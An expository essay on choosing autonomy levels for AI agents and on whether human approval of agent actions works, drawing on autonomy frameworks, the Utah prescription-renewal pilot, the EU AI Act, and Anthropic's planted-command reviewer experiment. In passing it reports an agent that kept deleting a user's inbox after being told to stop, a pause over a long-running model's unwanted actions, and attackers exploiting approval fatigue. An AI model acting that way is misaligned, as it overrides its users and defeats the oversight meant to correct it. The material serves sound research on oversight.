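In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil propose a procedure for choosing an agent's level of autonomy. They object that Feng and colleagues define user roles without giving a method for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of giving it more autonomy. They base the procedure on ordinary workplaces, where employees may need a manager's approval even for things they are able to do.

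They define five allowed autonomy levels:

- **A1, "hands on":** the agent performs a single limited task when a person calls it.
- **A2, "instructions on":** it gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- **A3, "eyes on":** it carries out work in several steps under supervision. A person must approve its actions, or the company must be able to reverse them or limit the damage.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set the goals and limits beforehand and do not approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
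- **A5, "mind off":** the organisation sets policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them.

A separate rating covers what the system can do, from recognising patterns (C1) to managing a whole operation independently (C5). This rating caps the permission, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether people could undo it and who would be accountable for it, and they lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

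ExxonMobil has applied the procedure to two deployed systems, each made up of several agents. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and complete the whole repair, so it is rated C4, but the company limits it to A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. A supervisor therefore monitors the results and approves the consequential steps.

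The other system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can complete analytical tasks by itself, so it is rated C3, but the company limits it to A2. The engineers make every important decision because wrongly sized equipment is hard to retrieve from the bottom of a well. If the company later finds a reliable way to check some small, reversible part of the work, it can raise the permission for that part without rating the system again.

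Both cases show that a large company can use the procedure on real systems. Zheng and colleagues also claim that the cases show it manages risk effectively, which goes too far because they give no figures for errors or accidents and don't compare the results with those at a higher or lower level. The administrative benefit is more convincing. When the company replaces a model with a better one, the capability rating may rise, but the agent gets no new powers until somebody decides to grant them.

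### Where the levels came from

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people controlled from a distance. No robot of the time could do such work alone, so designers had to decide how much control to give the computer. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, ranging from a person making and carrying out every decision to the computer acting by itself and informing the person only if it decides to.

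Their scale is still in use. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) use it as a reference for present-day AI in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*. They place an assistant that only makes suggestions at about levels two to four, one that carries out assigned tasks at five or six, and a system that can reorganise the work, including who takes part in it, at eight to ten.

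A single number cannot show which part of a job the computer has taken over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore graded automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. The firm with the invoices could automate the first two almost completely by having a model read every invoice and compare it with the order. The model could then recommend which invoices to pay and leave the payments to a clerk. That is a high degree of automation for gathering and analysis, a moderate one for deciding and none for acting. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Here, the clerk would no longer spend the day reading invoices but would have to judge recommendations about invoices that the model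 has read.

These scales still imply that people lose control as computers do more. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) disputes this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that good design can often provide plenty of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while its owner chooses what to photograph and can tap the screen to correct the focus.

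Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief in hospital. A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control for the patient. A machine could vary the dose according to the time of day and readings from sensors, but it could not measure how much pain the patient felt. Alternatively, the patient could squeeze a trigger to get more. To prevent an overdose, the device would block another dose for six to ten minutes and limit the total over a few hours. Shneiderman prefers a design that combines these features, in which the patient squeezes the trigger, software sets a suitable dose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

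This works because the patient knows something that the machine cannot measure. A manager who supervises a thousand software agents may have no such advantage, and the agents may have more information about the work than the manager does. Shneiderman's best examples, such as cameras and lifts, are also mature products that do well-understood jobs. He concedes that combining high automation with high control is still a research problem for complex tasks in changing conditions. His examples show that people can sometimes gain automation without giving up control, but they do not show that people can keep control in the long, open-ended projects that AI agents now take on.

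He also accepts that some systems should act without a person. An airbag, for example, has to inflate before anyone could approve it. Zheng and colleagues' cap conflicts with this, because it would let a system with such basic abilities act only when a person calls it. They do say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited job, but the cap doesn't allow this. A deployer who uses their procedure should make an exception for simple, well-tested automation.

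Morris and colleagues cite Shneiderman's view as compatible with theirs, and the two do agree on the main point, that a more capable machine need not leave people with less control. But Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates or collaborators, on which the Collaborator level is based. He worries that such language obscures human responsibility. If an accountant prepares a firm's books with an AI model and they turn out to be wrong, the tax authorities will pursue the firm and the accountant, even if the accountant saw the model as an equal partner.

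### Whether one scale is enough

Several airlines first based their operations on rigidly defined levels of automation, ranked in a simple hierarchy, according to an American aviation report cited in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The airlines found that pilots turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations, which do not form a hierarchy. They then changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

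Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the levels predict how well people perform. They re-examined Onnasch and colleagues' review of 18 experiments, most of which used students doing laboratory tasks. Only four had other participants, such as airline pilots and air traffic controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to these four. Across the five studies, they list 15 correlations between the level of automation and an outcome such as task performance, workload or awareness of the situation, and 12 are zero. In the nuclear experiment, awareness improved with more automation, but performance and workload showed no relationship with it.

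There are only five studies, and a correlation of zero may mean only that an experiment was too small to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt the ranking method that produced the correlations, and they accept that levels can predict results in simple settings. Still, the evidence gives little reason for a firm to expect that moving an agent up or down one level will affect its staff's performance in a predictable way. None of these experiments tested language models, so the firm would have to test the effect itself.

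A second problem is that a scale combines permissions that people could grant separately. Hasan and colleagues identify four: to carry out a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks, and to change how people and AI work together. They treat autonomy as depending on the task and the situation, so one agent can have different permissions in different places. This clearly improves on giving each agent a single label. But they then arrange the permissions into five levels of their own, and always grant the second and third permissions together.

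The scale devised by Hasan and colleagues has five levels, but they cover only four of the 16 possible combinations of four yes-or-no permissions. One of the missing combinations would suit the firm well. It could let an agent divide the month-end accounts into smaller jobs and do them, but forbid it to start work nobody had requested. That agent would have too much freedom for one level of the scale and too little for the next.

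The scales are still useful, although the objection is right about how to configure a system. A regulator or board of directors comparing hundreds of agents cannot read every permission of each one. A label such as "user as approver" quickly tells them roughly how involved people are, and Zheng and colleagues chose five levels partly so that lawyers and risk managers could apply them. The people who run a particular agent also need the details. They should record what it may read, decide, change and start, and how someone can take over, and treat the level only as a summary.

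### The 2023 predictions in 2026

When Morris and colleagues published their scale in 2023, they predicted that Exceptional AGI or superintelligence would unlock full autonomy. They marked autonomous personal assistants "not yet unlocked" and kept that label in their September 2025 revision. Today's best models rate at about Competent overall, two levels below Exceptional, but people already let them run for long stretches without approving each step, as with Fable 5.2's eight-day software project and OpenAI's always-on dots.

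Signs of this appeared before 2026. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues classed Devin, a software engineering agent, and Manus, a general assistant, at the approver level. They put two research systems at the observer level: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates scientific research. Voyager dates from 2023, the same year as the prediction, but Minecraft is a closed environment where mistakes harm nobody.

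The table predicted that people would start using agents with little supervision later than they did. It is harder to say whether its forecast of successful full autonomy was wrong, because Morris and colleagues count full autonomy as successful only if the system behaves as people intend and consults them when it should. The unwanted actions that made OpenAI pause staff use of its long-running model suggest that such systems did not yet meet this condition. Dots also fall short of full autonomy because, even without step-by-step approval, their users' rules and a separate check still limit them.

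The table by Morris and colleagues gives one threshold for all tasks, but they also expected uneven capability to "unlock" higher autonomy for the tasks at which a general system was strongest. Programming is one of today's models' strengths, so Fable 5.2's project fits that expectation better than it fits the table. The word "unlock" is ambiguous, though, because it covers both whether people adopt an arrangement and whether it works well. Companies adopted long unattended runs before anyone had shown that agents could reliably recognise when they needed help.

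The claim that capability does not determine autonomy has held up better. Zheng and colleagues expect most real uses of agents to stay between A1 and A3. They limit each agent in their data repair system to about three or four steps of reasoning at a time because they do not trust language models over longer chains. Long autonomous work was technically possible at the time of both this system and Fable 5.2's eight-day run. ExxonMobil chose short chains and a supervisor for data that its drilling operations rely on. The Fable 5.2 demonstration began in an empty folder, where a failed run would have wasted little more than time and computing power.

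## Matching the role to the task

One agent can need several roles, so a firm does better to choose a role for each kind of action. For example, an invoice agent can match invoices to orders while the clerk is at lunch. But it should not change a supplier's bank details until somebody has phoned the supplier, because fraudsters often send fake requests for this change.

### Six questions about each action

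The firm first lists what the agent might do and splits any item whose consequences vary widely. "Pay an invoice" is too broad if it covers both $40 of stationery and $400,000 of machinery. The firm then decides most items by asking six questions.

The firm should first consider how bad an error would be and whether anyone could undo it, because the answers limit how much freedom the agent can have. It should consider the worst plausible mistake as well as the typical one. The firm can also make some errors easier to undo. For example, if a bank holds every payment until five o'clock, a clerk who spots a mistake at three can still cancel the payment.

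When a person should step in depends partly on how easily they can check the result. Comparing two totals takes seconds, so a clerk can approve the work beforehand or check a sample later. Checking whether an AI agent has accounted for a disputed contract correctly may take as long as doing the job, in which case a person might as well lead and ask the AI for help.

The need for speed can justify letting an agent act alone, but only if acting wrongly would do less harm than waiting. An agent that freezes a suspicious payment within seconds may save the money, and a clerk can release the payment that afternoon if it was legitimate. Urgency is a much worse reason to let an agent send money, because fraudsters often claim that their invoices are urgent.

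Somebody also has to answer for the result, and that person needs the time, information and authority to reject it. A clerk who signs 600 payments in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, which is too little to take real responsibility for them. Finally, the firm should ask whether its staff need practice at the task, as trainees do.

| Kind of action | Answers that decide the role | Who does what |
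|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | Little harm; easy to correct and check | The agent acts alone and a clerk checks a sample |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Large loss, hard to recover; a phone call settles it | The agent prepares the change; a clerk phones the supplier and approves it |
| Freezing a suspicious payment | Urgent, but easy to reverse | The agent acts at once and a clerk reviews it the same day |
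| Accounting for a disputed contract | Costly error, slow to check; the finance director signs the accounts | The director decides and asks the AI for help |
| Reconciling one small supplier's account | Trainees need the practice | A trainee does it by hand, then compares the result with the agent's |

### Agent profiles and risk tiers

Published frameworks can help a firm notice risks its own list has missed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, the agent's power to change its surroundings, depends on how much the agent can do there and how much those surroundings matter to people.

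| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go, so its mistakes matter much less. The car is less general than either chatbot but needs closer watching.

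Each rating informs a different part of oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think periodic review may be enough for an agent that does one automated task, while a highly autonomous agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Agents with higher efficacy need stronger safety measures. Goal complexity affects how people can check the work. They can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but a long plan that balances several competing aims is hard to judge directly. An agent's generality helps show whether rules for one industry will cover it.

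The efficacy rating comes from a grid with three kinds of environment: simulated, physical, and "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people. A bank transfer fits none of these well, because the agent can make it without a person and nothing physical moves, yet the money may be gone for good. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the grid needs refining and suggest reversibility and speed as possible additions. They also advise reassessing an agent for each deployment.

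*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides a more detailed checklist. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, authority to act, data sensitivity and how many people an error could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does an arrangement in which the user only observes. A firm therefore cannot offset one serious danger with low scores on the other dimensions. The framework also averages the scores, but the average cannot change the tier. Any agent that reaches the 1.5 average needed for medium risk must have scored at least 2 on some dimension, which already makes it at least medium risk.

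If the invoice agent can make payments, it scores 3 for authority, which puts it in the high tier and calls for rigorous controls such as validation by an outside party. If it can only prepare payments, it scores 2 and falls in the medium tier, provided nothing else scores 3. The controls there include a kill switch and closer monitoring. The firm can therefore score several versions of the agent to see which extra controls each permission calls for.

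One drawback of the rule is that long-term memory also scores 3, so an assistant that only reads public documents but remembers past sessions would be in the same tier as one that moves the company's money. None of the twelve dimensions covers how easily a person can check the work or whether staff need the practice. A firm can use the tier to decide how much care to take, but it still has to work out whether putting a person in the loop would help.

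### Whether adding a person improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, tested the common assumption that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

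On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors AI therefore has reason to do so, but if it could let the AI act alone, adding a doctor might make results worse.

For choosing roles, the average result matters less than whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and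 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. On decision tasks, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. They did significantly better on creating content than on decisions, though only about a tenth of the data came from content creation tasks.

These experiments predate today's models, and trials in medicine have since given mixed results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

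Goh and colleagues published a second trial in 2025, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so there was no sign that physicians improved on the AI's performance on these tasks.

Members of the public did much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details or failed to pick up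 a correct suggestion. All three trials used written cases and models now well behind the best, so the figures will have changed, but giving a model more medical knowledge does not by itself get patients to mention the right symptoms.

A reviewer can also make an accurate system worse by overturning its correct decisions. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer catches half the errors but overturns 2% of the correct decisions. That removes 100 errors and adds 196, so the pair makes 296 errors where the AI alone made 200. If the AI had got 2,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would have removed 1,000 errors and added 160, reducing the total to 1,160. As models improve, a reviewer whose skill has not changed can start to add more errors than they remove.

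### When a review pays for itself

Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, which they seldom are. A firm deciding whether to review an action also needs to know what an error costs and what the review costs. Ignoring wrongly overturned decisions for the moment, review pays when

error rate × catch rate × harm per error > cost of one review.

The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer stops. Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice agent gets 2% of payments wrong, each error costs $200, and a clerk's review costs $1 per payment. A clerk who catches half the errors saves $2 per payment (0.02 × 0.5 × $200), so the review is worthwhile. A clerk who catches only 10% saves $0.40, so the firm loses $0.60 on every payment it reviews. If each error costs $5,000, even a clerk with a 10% catch rate saves $10 per payment.

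Overturning correct decisions also costs money. Suppose 98% of reviewed payments are valid, and stopping a valid one costs $50 in late fees and phone calls. A clerk who wrongly stops 1% of valid payments then costs the firm an average of $0.49 per payment reviewed (0.98 × 0.01 × $50). At 3%, the cost is $1.47.

| Harm per error | Catch rate | Net gain per review, no valid payments stopped | Net gain, 1% stopped | Net gain, 3% stopped |
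|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50% | $1.00 | $0.51 | −$0.47 |
| $200 | 10% | −$0.60 | −$1.09 | −$2.07 |
| $5,000 | 10% | $9.00 | $8.51 | $7.53 |

When errors are cheap, a slightly over-cautious clerk can make an otherwise worthwhile review cost more than it saves. Almost any review is better than none when errors are expensive, but a firm facing $5,000 errors should still look for a reviewer who catches more than one in ten.

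Reviewing only the riskiest payments may work better still, but only if the agent is well calibrated. Suppose it can flag 5% of payments that contain half of all its errors. One in five of the flagged payments is then wrong. The clerk who catches only 10% of errors, and was not worth paying to review everything, now saves $4 on each flagged payment (0.2 × 0.1 × $200).

The formula leaves out some benefits of reviews. The firm learns from them how often the agent makes mistakes, which it needs to know to use the formula. Reviews also keep a person familiar with the work. An average harm can also mislead if one error in a thousand would bankrupt the firm. A better model's errors may be subtler, so the catch rate can fall along with the error rate. A firm that changes its model should therefore measure both again.

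### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been testing a gradual handover from physicians to AI. In January 2026, Doctronic launched a system there that renews prescriptions. The state set the terms in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and the original list of 192 drugs excludes controlled substances.

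A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the medicine. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It recommends renewal if the case is routine and passes the patient to a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

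Doctronic's original schedule reduced the physicians' role in three phases. They would check renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then only 5–10% of renewals each month. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per drug on average. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve the move to the second phase. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

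This is a clear improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence of reliability with blood thinners, which are also on the list. But 250 cases is still a small sample. Even if physicians found no serious errors in it, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the next 1,000 renewals would contain about 12 serious errors, and physicians would review them only after the prescriptions had gone out. Monthly sampling is even weaker. If one renewal in 500 were seriously wrong, a sample of 50 would include such a case only about one month in ten.

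The early safety record is reassuring, though limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its system's disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. However, outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system.

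Results for the first five months were released in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reported that the system referred the other 28% to a physician. So in about 6.5% of all cases, the system would have renewed a prescription when the reviewing physician disagreed. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

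Whether 91% is good depends on how often physicians agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reported that the two rates were about equal and described the system as generally over-cautious. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. For a similar pilot by another company, Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

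Doctronic's system would fail that test, but a high pass mark can also cause problems. If two physicians reviewing the same cases agree only about 91% of the time, a system can reach 98% only on easier cases or with reviewers who tend to defer to it. A fairer test would have physicians record their own decisions before seeing the AI's, and would count dangerous disagreements separately from differences of opinion.

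In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused but could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks, News From The States reported. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That answers the board's worry about the first phase but not about the later ones. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made the same objection to staged pilots in general, warning that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

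Occasional review can be reasonable once the error rate is known to be low and the likely harm is small, as the cost calculation shows. The state similarly demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. For pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, such as mild acne, the state requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription at first. Physicians can review prescriptions after they are issued only if the system has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed none of the warning signs that should make it stop.

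The benefits are harder to judge, because the system can save physicians little time while they check every renewal, and the state planned to measure most of the benefits only in later phases. Meanwhile, the state has widened the programme. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Doctronic's first term was due to end that month, and the state has to decide whether to extend it.

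## Checking whether human supervision works

Requiring a clerk to approve every payment protects a firm's money only if the clerk notices the bad payments. Tests suggest that people who supervise AI agents often miss the agents' bad actions. Psychologists understood much of the reason decades before AI agents existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about people who supervise automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often automated a plant because they thought its human operators were unreliable, but they left those operators every task that nobody knew how to automate. This usually meant watching the automatic controls and taking over when something went wrong.

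Taking over from automation demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong, but automation gives operators less practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Operators who only watch also know less about what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

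Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this job, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer runs the process because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

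Her remedies included a short spell of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

Supervising an AI agent that asks for approval 100 times a day is difficult in a similar way to monitoring a silent control panel. Nearly every request is harmless, so the reviewer comes to expect that the next one will be too.

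### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Act defines these mostly by use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An agent that only pays a firm's invoices would probably fall outside both.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

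- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

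None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Systems in service before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

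Meeting the stop requirement takes more than being able to type an instruction to the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many errors human reviewers must catch. A company could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and the reviewers might still approve nearly everything. If a regulator asked whether oversight was effective, a measurement of the share of errors reviewers catch would be much better evidence than a description of the controls.

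### How people supervise a coding agent

Programmers began supervising agents in large numbers earlier than most other workers, so much of the evidence comes from them. Many report approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity regard this fatigue as a core weakness of approval systems. It also cites work by Google DeepMind on attackers who might cause the fatigue deliberately, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

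In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. According to a summary, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one message from the user), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

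Users' attention may lapse as they get used to the agent. Or they may move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Singapore Consensus favours the second explanation and describes oversight as changing form rather than disappearing. Claude also stopped to ask for guidance more often on complex tasks, so users were not the only source of checks.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often, and still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Interruptions may also have risen because users who approve everything in advance can stop the agent only by interrupting, while those who approve each action can refuse one. Automatic approval does not always mean that a user has stopped caring. Claude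 Code asked about every action by default at the time, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caveat that some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

A user can interrupt an agent often without looking out for danger, so it would help to know why people interrupt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

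Wu and colleagues also compared how carefully developers read the agent's code with how carefully they approved its actions, such as running a command or opening a file of passwords. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate with closer checks or more safeguards. In many kinds of work, they approved more actions without a close look.

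Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Even so, the gap does not mean that warnings make people careless, and all these figures are self-reported.

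The same developer may watch closely for a bad design, because she cares about the design and will have to live with it, but approve file access without thinking about it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Poorly designed approval prompts can also weaken human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do, so even an alert reviewer could not make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything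 its author wrote into it.

None of this shows how many dangerous actions reviewers miss, because nobody counts the ones that pass unnoticed. To measure that, someone has to plant dangerous requests and see which reviewers stop them.

### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

Anthropic ran such a test before making an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team plans in August. The reviewer is a separate model that checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains an earlier version. The agent could read files and edit those in the project without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, went through a quick filter that was set to block when in doubt, and the reviewer then reasoned more carefully about anything the filter flagged. The reviewer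 received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not lead it to approve an action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

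The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how many commands each stopped that the other missed, so the full breakdown can be calculated.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the automated reviewer could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have raised the automated reviewer's catch rate by only about half a percentage point, and the person would have had to answer every prompt in every session.

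The testers added so little partly because they were worst at catching the commands the reviewer missed. They rejected 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. A person who stopped half of those 116 commands would raise the combined total to 995, or 94.5%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a distracted person, but it does not show that a second check is pointless.

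The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later figure may include more of the careless ones. Either way, a firm that tested its clerks only at the start of the day would overestimate how well they supervise.

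Anthropic draws a similar lesson from ordinary use of Claude Code, where people reject only 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The low figure doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. The two rates also measure different things, since someone may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap shows that people do push back when they get a decision they can understand and care about.

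Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used a model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that, on average, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Asking people to approve each command makes them check the kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent. The firm with the invoices could instead show its clerk one proposed payment run, with the total, the new suppliers and any unusual amounts at the top, rather than 40 separate requests. It would then need software to ensure the agent paid exactly what the clerk had approved.

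### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer prompts. It reports that business customers who use the automated reviewer submit about 25% more code changes. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small biases to explain. But Anthropic both built the reviewer and decided which commands counted as dangerous, so the reviewer may do better on this test than on dangers nobody at the company had thought of.

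The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, and they may not have known which files mattered. A developer who has spent a month on software would probably look harder at a command that could erase it. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than a developer rushing to meet a deadline. Nobody can tell from this experiment which effect is larger.

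It also compares the automated reviewer with people who read the prompts, which many Claude Code users don't do. By June, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off entirely or told the agent to stop asking about commands. For them, an automated reviewer is better than no check at all.

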